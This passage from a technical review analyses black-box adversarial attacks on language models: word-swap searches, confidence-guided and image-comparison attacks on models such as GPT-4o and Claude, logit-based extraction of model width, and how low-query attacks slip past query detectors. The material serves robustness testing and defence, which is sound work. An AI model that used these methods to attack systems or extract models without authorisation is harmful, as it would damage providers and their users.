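$I$ is 1 if the word is visible and 0 if not. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and $\theta_i$ serves as the importance of word $i$. The attack is named after LIME, which is this method of explaining a single prediction. A 20-word review takes 20 queries, and each returns only a right or wrong answer, so the ranking is rough. If the model keeps its answer on every copy, all the words come out equally unimportant.

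The attack then replaces words in order of importance, using up to 50 synonyms for each. Its beam search, of width 10, can't rank candidates by label probability, so it fills roughly a third of the beam with the candidates most similar to the original, a third with the least similar, and a third with random ones. With up to 1,000 queries against BERT on film reviews, this mixture succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 35.8% when the search kept only the most similar candidates and 31.5% when it kept only the least similar. Choosing the words at random instead of by the linear model lowered the success rate to 30.1%.

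*PivotAttack*, from March 2026, looks for a small group of words that holds the prediction in place. For a group $S$, it keeps those words, masks others at random and counts how often the answer stays the same. This share estimates

$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ keeps every word in } S\big)$$

$p_S$ is a sampling estimate with the same standard error as before, but the randomness comes from the masks, so it works even at temperature 0. The attack starts with five masked copies and skips the text if the answer is too stable. Otherwise it builds the group one word at a time, adding the word that raises $p_S$ most, until the estimate passes 0.85. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest $p_S$ of any single word but did not pass 0.85, while "great" and "character" together did.

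A multi-armed bandit algorithm concentrates the queries on the groups that are hardest to place above or below the threshold. The attack can use up to 80% of its query budget on this stage. It then replaces the words in the group with the synonyms that keep the sentence most similar to the original.

With the published settings, the algorithm's mathematical guarantee is nearly meaningless. It ensures only that the chosen group is within 0.9 of the best possible $p_S$, with a probability of at least 0.15. The query budget is also small. For an 18-word review, 80 queries allow four or five masked copies per candidate word, which gives a standard error of about 0.17. For a 133-word review, they don't cover one copy per word. The search still helps somewhat. Against an older type of neural network, replacing it with a random choice of group lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on film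 reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

### Results on large language models

The PivotAttack tests cover two small language models. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B both with the task given only in a prompt and after fine-tuning it for the task. Each dataset supplied 1,000 texts, and each attack had 100 queries per text.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | TextHoaxer | LimeAttack | PivotAttack |
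|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | Gemma 3 1B, prompted | 71.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| film reviews | Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 79.7% | 41.1% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| film reviews | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 28.1% | 30.0% | 32.1% |
| Yelp reviews | Gemma 3 1B, prompted | 81.7% | 25.5% | 38.6% | 39.8% |
| Yelp reviews | Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 89.0% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Yelp reviews | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
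| Yahoo questions | Gemma 3 1B, prompted | 19.6% | 82.8% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Yahoo questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 23.7% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Yahoo questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 64.0% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 46.2% |

The highest success rates are the least informative. Yahoo questions fall into ten topics, so guessing gets 10% right, and the prompted Qwen model got only 23.7%. An attack that overturns 93.5% of those correct answers is mostly disturbing a model that could barely do the task. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate halved. PivotAttack leads in every row, but often by very little. On film reviews, it beats LimeAttack against the prompted Qwen model by one point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for some 800 reviews.

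Zhu and colleagues tested LimeAttack on older closed models, using 100 film reviews with 100 queries each. It succeeded 25% of the time on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 61% on GPT-3. Their formula divides the number of altered texts that get a wrong answer by the total number of texts, which would count reviews the model misread from the start as successes. ChatGPT was 92% accurate and GPT-3 was 82% accurate, so the attack's success rates by the usual definition may be closer to 18% and 52%.

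Success rates were higher in the LBA tests, again without a limit on changed words. With 50 queries per film review, the shared random start succeeded on 89.6% of reviews for Llama 2, 96.6% for Vicuna and 71.7% for a GPT-4o model. On the GPT-4o model, TextHoaxer changed 32.6% of the words and LBA changed 19.8%. In the paper, that model has the name of a text-to-speech version of GPT-4o mini, so it is unclear which model was tested.

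Wang, Liang and colleagues compared their transfer attack on GPT-4o with three hard-label searches. LimeAttack succeeded on 23.1% of emotion texts and 31.1% of graded film reviews, with about 26 queries each. LeapAttack and HQA-Attack succeeded on between 30.3% and 36.3%, with about seven queries each. For GPT-4.1, the figures for those two attacks are identical on both datasets, including the query counts, which suggests a copying error. None of these tests includes a model newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

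### Answers outside the label set

A hard-label search treats any reply other than the label as wrong. That works for a BERT classifier, which can output only its own classes, but a language model can write anything. Wang, Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to choose from six emotions, including joy, and replies "Happy". If the label is joy, the reply is right in meaning, but an exact comparison counts it as an error. A search that starts from such a reply will keep restoring words as long as the model writes "Happy", and will end with a text that exposes no weakness. Estimating the probability of joy by counting replies also goes wrong, because every "Happy" lowers the estimate even though no wrong answer has become more likely.

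The PivotAttack tests excluded texts that a language model refused to answer. This prevents refusals from being counted as successes, but a tester who does the same can't find perturbations that cause refusals, which may matter in a deployed system.

The transfer attack by Wang, Liang and colleagues trains its surrogate on groups of similar meaning instead of exact labels. It uses a sentence encoder to turn each text and the closed model's reply into vectors, joins the two vectors, and groups the results with k-means clustering. "Happy" and "joy" have similar vectors, so they tend to end up in the same group whether or not "Happy" was a permitted answer. The surrogate therefore has a fixed set of groups to predict, whatever the closed model replies. Increasing the number of groups from two to four raised the average success rate from 38.0% to 50.4%, but lowered the similarity between the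 altered and original texts from 0.976 to 0.947.

The same method covers classifiers that give a text several labels, with the number varying between texts. For these classifiers, the score is the share of the original labels that the attack removed. If the attack changes the labels from joy, surprise and love to joy alone, the score is two thirds.

But for language models, they use the groups only during the search. Any change of reply still counts as a success, including a change from "joy" to "Happy" or from a wrong label to the correct one. A tester can avoid both errors by matching each reply to the nearest permitted label before comparing it with the correct answer, and by reporting replies that match no label separately.

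## Can a model's stated confidence replace a hidden probability?

Estimating a label's probability by counting answers can take hundreds of replies per candidate, while asking the model how confident it is takes one or two. If its stated confidence fell whenever the hidden label probability fell, a tester could run the word-by-word search on Claude almost as if Anthropic returned log-probabilities. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Formento and colleagues used stated confidence to guide a search and did better than the hard-label attacks, but other researchers have found that stated confidence is only loosely related to token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's confidence ratings were useless for a search on images, but its answers to comparison questions were useful.

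### Guesses and confidence levels

Formento and colleagues send the model two requests for each text. They first ask for several guesses at the label: 20 for SST-2 and AG-News, and six for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They then show the model its guesses and ask for a confidence level for each, from Highest, High, Medium, Low and Lowest. These levels are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and each guess also earns its label one extra point. If $\alpha_c$ is the total for label $c$, the score is

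$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{1 + \sum_j \alpha_j}$$

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. It works as a weighted vote. Suppose the model makes six guesses about a film review. Five are Positive, with confidence levels Highest, High, High, Medium and Medium, which gives 24 points. One is Negative with level Low, which gives 3. The score for Positive is 24/28, or 0.86. After a word swap, the model guesses Positive four times (High, Medium, Medium, Low) and Negative twice (Medium, Low). The score falls to 16/24, or 0.67, so the attack keeps the swap.

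The score changes mostly when guesses switch label, and the confidence levels have less effect. If all 20 guesses are Positive, the score is 0.992 when every level is Highest and 0.976 when every level is Lowest. So the method is similar to counting repeated answers, except that all the guesses come from one reply.

Formento and colleagues also estimated confidence by counting answers across 20 separate replies at a temperature of 1. On SST-2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AUROC was nearly the same for stated confidence (0.970) and counting (0.963). AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random pair of examples correctly, here apparently a positive and a negative review, and guessing gives 0.5. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods measure confidence, because a classifier that returned only labels and was right on 90% of each class would reach 0.90. On StrategyQA, stated confidence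 reached only 0.661.

### Results of the guided search

The attack picks up to five words at random and tries up to ten synonyms for each. It rejects any altered text whose similarity to the original is below 0.84, and keeps a substitution if it lowers the score of the current label. In one example, the classifier gave a positive review a score of 0.13 for Negative. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised this to 0.33, and then replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78, which changed the predicted label. A hard-label search would have detected no effect from the first swap. A reader might say the first swap removed some of the praise.

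For each dataset, the table compares the attack with the more successful of two hard-label attacks, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer. The calibration error is for stated confidence, and the query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Model | Dataset | Calibration error | Hard-label: success | Queries | Stated confidence: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SST-2 | 0.126 | 9.73% | 83.0 | 19.73% | 25.6 |
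| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AG-News | 0.138 | 26.71% | 152.9 | 30.74% | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | StrategyQA | 0.049 | 29.67% | 19.8 | 45.67% | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SST-2 | 0.154 | 16.08% | 183.6 | 17.94% | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AG-News | 0.122 | 26.43% | 76.7 | 38.33% | 42.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | StrategyQA | 0.130 | 30.99% | 21.3 | 39.26% | 11.4 |

The guided attack succeeded more often in every row, though by less than two points for Mistral on SST-2. Formento and colleagues appear to count the two requests for each text as one query, so a tester who pays per request would pay for roughly twice the number in the last column.

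The guided attack starts from the original text and changes little, while the hard-label attacks start from heavily altered texts, many of which the similarity limit probably rules out. Some of the guided attack's advantage may therefore come from the direction of its search rather than from the confidence scores.

Formento and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the order in which the attack tries words. Instead of using a random order, they adapted TextFooler's deletion method and ranked words by how much deleting each one lowered the model's stated confidence. This raised the success rate from 19.73% to 28.32% for Llama on SST-2, and from 38.33% to 49.56% for Mistral on AG-News, so stated confidence must contain some information about which words matter. For Llama on StrategyQA, ranking made no real difference (45.67% against 44.82%), which fits the low AUROC there. The attack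 succeeded most often on the dataset where its signal was worst, probably because a model that gets only 60% of yes-or-no questions right is easy to push toward either answer.

Raising the temperature from about 0 to 0.7 increased the attack's success rate from 19.73% to 35.79% for Llama on SST-2, and from 38.33% to 78.44% for Mistral on AG-News. As with hard-label searches, some of the added successes are probably random wrong answers.

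Formento and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o, with up to 20 synonyms per word. The guided attack succeeded on 14.58% of SST-2 reviews, 9.2% of AG-News items and 29.69% of StrategyQA questions, while SSPAttack succeeded on 5.32%, 1.14% and 20.0%. With 50 synonyms, more words and ranking by deletion, the guided rates rose to 28.42%, 14.77% and 36.76%, but each success on AG-News took an average of 412 queries. OpenAI returns log-probabilities for GPT-4o, so Formento and colleagues could have measured how much worse the search did without them, but they compared it only with SSPAttack.

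They also took the label with the highest score as the model's answer, so a success means that the weighted vote changed. A system that asks for one label may still give the right one, so a tester has to retry any perturbation found this way with the real system's prompt.

### Rewording the request

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, kept this scoring method and added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be careful. They tried three versions, one of which told the model to verify the relevant information before responding. Such wording can change the stated confidence even when the label stays the same.

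For Llama on SST-2, the best of the three sentences lowered the calibration error from 0.126 to 0.073. The same sentence raised Mistral's error from 0.154 to 0.167 on SST-2 and from 0.130 to 0.181 on StrategyQA, so the results do not support Chen and colleagues' claim that their prompts consistently improved calibration.

Their attack succeeded much more often than the original one:

| Model | Dataset | Original guided attack | With new prompts and word merging |
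|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SST-2 | 19.73% | 33.93% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AG-News | 30.74% | 35.95% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | StrategyQA | 45.67% | 77.00% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SST-2 | 17.94% | 30.17% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AG-News | 38.33% | 54.19% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | StrategyQA | 39.26% | 75.73% |

Besides swapping synonyms, the new attack can merge neighbouring words and replace them with a language model's suggestion, which gives it up to twice as many candidates per position. Chen and colleagues did not test the new prompts without word merging, so the gain could come from either the prompts or the merging. Ranking words by deletion had already brought the original attack to 28.32% for Llama on SST-2, which is more than half of the improvement. The new attack's success also varied widely between models. On StrategyQA, it succeeded on 12.37% of the questions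 that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, compared with 77.00% for Llama.

### A single number barely moves

The simplest way to get a stated confidence is to ask the model for one answer and a number between 0 and 1. When Formento and colleagues did this with Llama, the attack's success rate fell from 19.73% to 16.67% on SST-2 and from 45.67% to 25.85% on StrategyQA. They suggest that a single number gives the search a coarser signal than many guesses do.

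A model's stated confidence can be coarse. Zhang and colleagues adversarially perturbed an image, using the true logit of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model, to guide the changes. At each step they also asked the model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the image contained a dog. The replies were almost all 0, 5 or 95. In a search that relied on these ratings, most changes would appear to have no effect, and then the confidence would suddenly collapse. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in closed models.

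Small text models have a similar problem. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when asked for a percentage, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of the models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentage does.

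In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) removed words from questions in order of importance. Even with most of the words gone, the average stated confidence of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 stayed within 15% of its original value, while the answers changed more and more often. On adversarial reviews from the AdvGLUE benchmark, stated confidence fell by at most 5%, although they lowered accuracy.

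They also ran a version of TextFooler that ranked words and chose synonyms by stated confidence. Averaged over three question sets and four ways of asking, it lowered stated confidence on 29.3% of questions and changed 22.2% of the answers that had been correct. A simpler attack that made random substitutions, swaps and deletions lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions and changed 42.0% of the correct answers. The two attacks are not quite comparable, because deleting words can damage a question more than replacing them with synonyms, but ranking by stated confidence gave no visible advantage. The largest drops in confidence came on questions where the answer also changed, but confidence would have to fall before the answer changes to guide a search.

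Stated confidence can also fall without the model moving towards a wrong answer. When Obadinma and Zhu added "I'm 25% Confident" to the questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell by 62.2 points to 32.3, but only 3.3% of its correct answers changed. A search guided by stated confidence and free to add such a phrase would record a large drop in confidence but find almost no errors. Synonym swaps usually can't add such a phrase, but the example shows that stated confidence can respond to wording about confidence instead of to the difficulty of the question.

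### Asking which of two images is less likely

Zhang and colleagues replace the rating with a comparison. They show the model the current image and a slightly changed copy, and ask which is less likely to contain the object. The search keeps the change only if the model picks the copy. Each change adds a coloured square at a random place, within the same limit on colour values as the transfer attacks.

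They checked these answers against the true logits of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that, on average, the answers followed the logits well. When the model wrongly preferred the new image, the two logits were close, so the mistake did little harm to the search. It more often rejected changes that had helped, which slows the search but does not send it the wrong way.

The tests again used 57 images, with up to 1,000 queries per image. The first two results columns below show the same kind of search guided by comparison questions and by real log-probabilities. In the last two, the search starts from the transferred images.

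| Model | Comparisons | Log-probabilities | Transfer, then comparisons | Transfer, then log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 96.5% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 47.4% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3% | 45.6% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1% | 10.5% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
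| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not returned | 80.7% | not returned |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not returned | 59.6% | not returned |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not returned | 56.1% | not returned |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not returned | 64.9% | not returned |

On the six models that return log-probabilities, the search succeeded on about 30% of images on average when guided by comparison questions and about 69% when guided by log-probabilities. Comparisons did better only on Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, with 16 successes against six, and the log-probability search did unusually badly there. Comparison questions are therefore a poor substitute where log-probabilities are available, but on Claude and GPT-5 mini they gave the search a signal it would otherwise lack. When the search started from transferred images, comparisons raised the success rate on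 Claude Opus 4 from 31.6% (18 images) to 64.9% (37 images).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack this way. The Qwen models fit that pattern, with attack success rates of 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% from smallest to largest. But when the attack used log-probabilities, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to fool. The larger models were apparently easier to attack without log-probabilities because they were better at comparing images, not because they were more fragile. The smallest always chose the first image, even after the researchers swapped the order, so its answers carried no information. The other families don't fit the pattern well. The results for the two Llama models differ by one image, and Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to attack than Claude Opus 4.

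A tester can detect this kind of position bias by asking each question twice with the order reversed, which doubles the number of queries. Including a few pairs of identical inputs would show how often the model picks the second one.

Targeted attacks were harder. For these, the model is asked which image is more likely to contain the chosen object but not the original one. The Qwen and Llama models could not answer well enough for any targeted attack based on their answers to succeed, but targeted attacks on both families did succeed when they used log-probabilities. On GPT-5 mini, comparisons raised the targeted success rate from 70.1% for transferred images to 79.0%.

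The same questions may work less well for choosing word swaps. In one published example, GPT-5 mini preferred the changed image because a purple square covered the part where the fish was visible. A model that answers this way is judging how much evidence the image contains. This is fairly harmless for images, because the limit on pixel changes leaves the fish recognisable. In a text, the swap that most weakens the evidence for "positive" may also change the correct label, as replacing "Perfect" with "Adequate" might, so a tester who uses comparisons on text needs strict checks on meaning. Finding the best of 40 substitutes takes only 39 questions if the winner of each comparison is compared with the next candidate.

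### What explains the disagreement

The findings conflict partly because the studies compare stated confidence with different probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and reports a correlation of 0.23, with log-probabilities explaining 4.9% of the variation in confidence. Obadinma and Zhu found weak or negative rank correlations, and agreement got worse on perturbed questions. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports strong positive correlations in reasoning models, but with the probabilities of discourse tokens, words such as "wait" that mark turns in the reasoning. This suggests that stated confidence reflects how the reasoning went, which differs from the probability of the label.

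These correlations also compare different questions or different traces, while a search compares versions of one question. Suppose a model states 95 on easy questions and 60 on hard ones, however they are worded. Its confidence would correlate well with its label probabilities across questions but be useless for choosing a synonym. Another model's confidence might rank the questions badly but fall by a few points whenever a swap lowered the label probability, which is enough for a search. The word-removal test by Obadinma and Zhu and the dog test by Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring this because both follow one input as it changes, and in both the stated confidence was nearly useless.

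Calibration error is an even weaker guide to whether the attack will work. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence never changes, so it can't help an attacker choose between perturbations. Llama's stated confidence had its lowest calibration error on StrategyQA, where it separated the two answers worst. The gain from ranking words is much better evidence than low calibration error, which Formento and colleagues take as a reason to expect the attack to work.

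The token probability of an answer depends on the prompt that comes before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and reading the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a confidence. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so token probability did worse than stated confidence (0.702) with the first prompt and better with the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt changed which measure did better by a statistically clear margin. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Two studies using different prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the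 same model, and a search needs the probability under the prompt that the deployed system uses.

Kim and Kang also asked models to rate answers they were given rather than their own. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was biased towards the model's own mistakes. A tester who wants to keep tracking label B after the model has switched to C would therefore probably get a poor estimate by asking "How likely is B?"

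The task seems to matter more than model size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model made good comparisons but gave useless ratings, so a larger model does not fix the rating. Stated confidence did best on sentiment and news topics and worst on StrategyQA, for GPT-4o as well as the small models, and Obadinma and Zhu used only question answering in their word-removal test. A model may have more to base its confidence on when it reads the tone of a review than when it half knows the answer to a question.

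How the model is asked for its confidence seems to matter most. One rating gave the search little useful information, 20 weighted guesses gave it some, and a direct comparison of two images gave it enough to succeed on about a third of the images for the typical model. One could test whether this holds for text by running the same word-by-word search on an open-weight model with the true label probability, with weighted guesses, with comparisons, and with a random choice among the permitted synonyms. The text experiments by Formento and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues lack the random-choice control, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the model's confidence and how much from trying up to 50 or more altered texts.

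## Does withholding log-probabilities protect a model or hide its weaknesses?

When a provider returns no log-probabilities, testers can count answers over many queries, search back from an input that produces a wrong answer, or ask the model to compare two inputs. These methods take more queries or work less well than reading the label probability. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes wrong answers harder to find for both testers and attackers, and it keeps competitors from learning some facts about how the model is built. But it doesn't change the model, so an input that produces a wrong answer will still do so for any user who sends it.

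### What outsiders can infer from probabilities

The last step of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the internal list of $d$ numbers for the text $x$, and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token and $d$ columns. The width $d$ is usually a few thousand, far smaller than the vocabulary. Every full set of logits is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns, and Carlini and colleagues used this to measure the width from outside the model. They collected full sets of logits for one random prompt after another until each new set was a weighted sum of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this happened after about 2,048 prompts. The same data also gives $W$, up to multiplication by an unknown $d \times d$ matrix.

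OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test their attack on five of its models. Finding the width cost about one dollar for ada (1,024) and two dollars for babbage (2,048). They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that copying the last layer of one GPT-3.5 Turbo version would cost up to 8,000 dollars, and did not attempt it.

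Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities and found that between 4,600 and 4,650 were independent. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and errors in the data can only raise the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion at a time.

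These discoveries seem of limited use to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing the width does not help anyone improve their own model. Distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first, is probably the larger commercial worry. A copier who receives the probabilities from the four-option question, and not just the model's top answer, B, also learns that the model gives C four times the probability of D, so the copy learns more from each question.

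Probabilities can also carry information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on models' logits could predict many attributes of the input that the question had not asked about. The classifiers did better than chance from the top 20 logits alone, with as few as 100 training examples. Users who see log-probabilities may therefore learn things that the provider or the author of a hidden prompt did not intend to share.

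A provider could reduce the first of these risks by scoring only a fixed set of answer tokens, such as the letters A to J. Carlini and colleagues' method needs logits for more tokens than the model's width, so such a service would never supply enough. The set would have to be fixed because users who could choose the tokens could work through the vocabulary a few at a time. A tester could still track label B, but so could an attacker, and someone copying the model would still get the extra information about each question.

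### How much each query gives away

The general argument for withholding is that an attacker who learns less from each reply needs more replies. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a formula:

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

$N$ is the number of queries, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure the attacker accepts. $I$ is the mutual information, in bits, between one reply and whatever fact the attacker wants to learn. One bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 13 queries if each reply carries half a bit, and about 664 if it carries a hundredth of a bit.

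The formula was tested on seven models with attacks on hidden text, deleted knowledge and safety training, but not with attacks that cause wrong labels. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning trace. For attacks that used each reply to choose the next query, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information per reply. Attacks that did not adapt gained nothing from logits because they did not use them.

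The formula can overestimate the number of queries needed. Suppose an attacker wants to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and one reply settles it for certain. That reply carries one bit, and a single query is enough, but the formula gives seven for a 1% chance of failure. The same problem appears when a tester counts answers to find out whether a label probability is 0.90 or 0.85. If both are equally likely beforehand, each sampled answer carries about 0.004 bits, so the formula gives roughly 1,040 replies for a 5% chance of error. Counting correct answers achieves the same error rate with about 475.

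The derivation holds when the attacker must identify one of very many possibilities, such as the exact wording of a hidden text. For word swaps, the formula is more useful as a guide to proportions: halving the information in each reply roughly doubles the number of queries.

Even if the rule gives only a proportion, it supports withholding log-probabilities, since an attacker learns far more from one log-probability than from one sampled answer. But the rule describes how many queries it takes to learn a particular fact, and an attacker who only wants a wrong answer may not need that fact. The hard-label attacks on BERT never estimated a probability, and with 1,000 queries per text they left it almost as inaccurate as RL-ATTACK did with 13 to 16. How much withholding protects a model therefore depends on whether something else limits the number of queries.

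### When a failed search looks like robustness

Withholding log-probabilities can also make a model look more robust than it is. A similar problem arose with image-model defences against gradient attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some used a step that has no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. In each case, the usual attack failed even though small changes to the image could still produce wrong answers.

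Athalye and colleagues then built attacks that worked around each obstacle. Some defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attack ran this step normally when computing the model's output but treated it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. For defences that used randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws, much as a tester averages the label probability over several reasoning traces. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. One of the two remaining defences, which trains the classifier on adversarial images, kept 47%.

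A search without log-probabilities can likewise fail because it has too little information to find the errors that exist. The image tests by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many errors such a search can miss. On the six models that return log-probabilities, they ran a search that started from transferred images, guided by either log-probabilities or comparison questions. With log-probabilities, the search fooled each model on 2 to 17 more of the 57 images, about nine more on average. A tester limited to comparison questions would have counted those images as ones the model withstood.

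Withholding log-probabilities differs from the defences that hide gradients in two ways. First, the nine defences were meant to withstand attackers who know the model's weights, and Athalye and colleagues deliberately left out one that claimed to stop only attackers without that knowledge. A provider that withholds log-probabilities may claim only to slow down outsiders, and errors found with the weights would not refute that claim. Second, Athalye and colleagues could work around a useless gradient because they had the weights, while the tester of a closed model can't recompute an exact label probability. Withholding log-probabilities is therefore a real obstacle to outsiders in a way that the broken defences were not, but it gives no reason to think that the model makes fewer errors.

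Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has stalled, most of which have a counterpart in text:

| Sign in a gradient attack | Counterpart in a search over text |
|---|---|
| an attack that uses no gradients does better | a transfer or hard-label attack beats a search guided by probabilities |
| random sampling finds errors that the attack misses | random permitted swaps cause errors that the guided search misses |
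| a larger permitted change brings no more success | permitting more changed words brings no more success |
| success stays below 100% with no limit on the change | some answers never change, even with every constraint removed |

The first of these appeared in the image tests on Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, where transfer alone did far better than the log-probability search. The last is a check on the tester's software. An attacker with no constraints could replace the whole question, so if the model's answer never changes, the test is almost certainly faulty. A script that records every missing log-probability as 0 would fail this check.

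A test that shows none of these signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every case. They also point out that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while a claim of robustness has to hold against every attack.

### Detecting repeated queries

A provider could keep returning probabilities and look for users who seem to be running a search. The ranked search over a 20-word sentence sends up to 121 requests, most of them nearly identical. The provider could store each account's recent requests, measure how similar they are, and slow down or block an account that sends too many close variants.

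Researchers have proposed detectors of this kind against both model copying and adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues consider them as a defence against their own method, but warn that attackers have often evaded such detectors, so a new one would have to improve on existing work. They also discuss limiting queries per prompt and raise two problems that also apply here. The provider has to store every user's requests, and to stop one person from using many accounts it has to compare requests across users, which creates a privacy risk.

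Detection also misses attacks that send the model few queries. The transfer attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent at most five altered versions of each text, after labelling 50 texts to train its surrogate. The word-by-word search depends most on log-probabilities and is also the easiest attack to detect. So detection and withholding log-probabilities both work best against the same kind of attack, and a provider that uses both may gain less than it expects.

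A detector can also flag people who aren't attacking the model, such as a developer who sends many near-copies of a prompt to test small changes, or a researcher who sends hundreds of identical requests to estimate a label probability by counting answers. However, a provider can exempt registered testers from the detector and still return log-probabilities to ordinary users.

### What evaluators lose

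Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that one benefit of log-probabilities for outside evaluators is reduced variance. Suppose a model gives the label with probability 0.80 on each of 500 questions. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a perturbation that lowers true accuracy by two points could easily go unnoticed. Reading the 500 label probabilities removes this source of noise. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator also can't easily check whether the model's token probabilities match its accuracy.

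Without log-probabilities, evaluators also lose a cheap way to notice that a provider has changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x" ten times before and ten times after a suspected change, each time requesting a single token with its log-probabilities. They average each token's log-probability within each set, then take the mean difference between the two sets across tokens. To see how often chance produces a difference that large, they shuffle the replies between the sets many times.

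In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, and its overall AUROC was 0.915. A method that compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compares longer generated texts reached 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain. Sampling a model every hour for a year costs about 14 cents with log-probabilities, 146 dollars with generated texts and 332 dollars with algebra questions.

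Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 models hosted by ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable, and none were in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed. Two providers replied to their questions but would not discuss the suspected changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the providers had updated a model or only their hardware and software.

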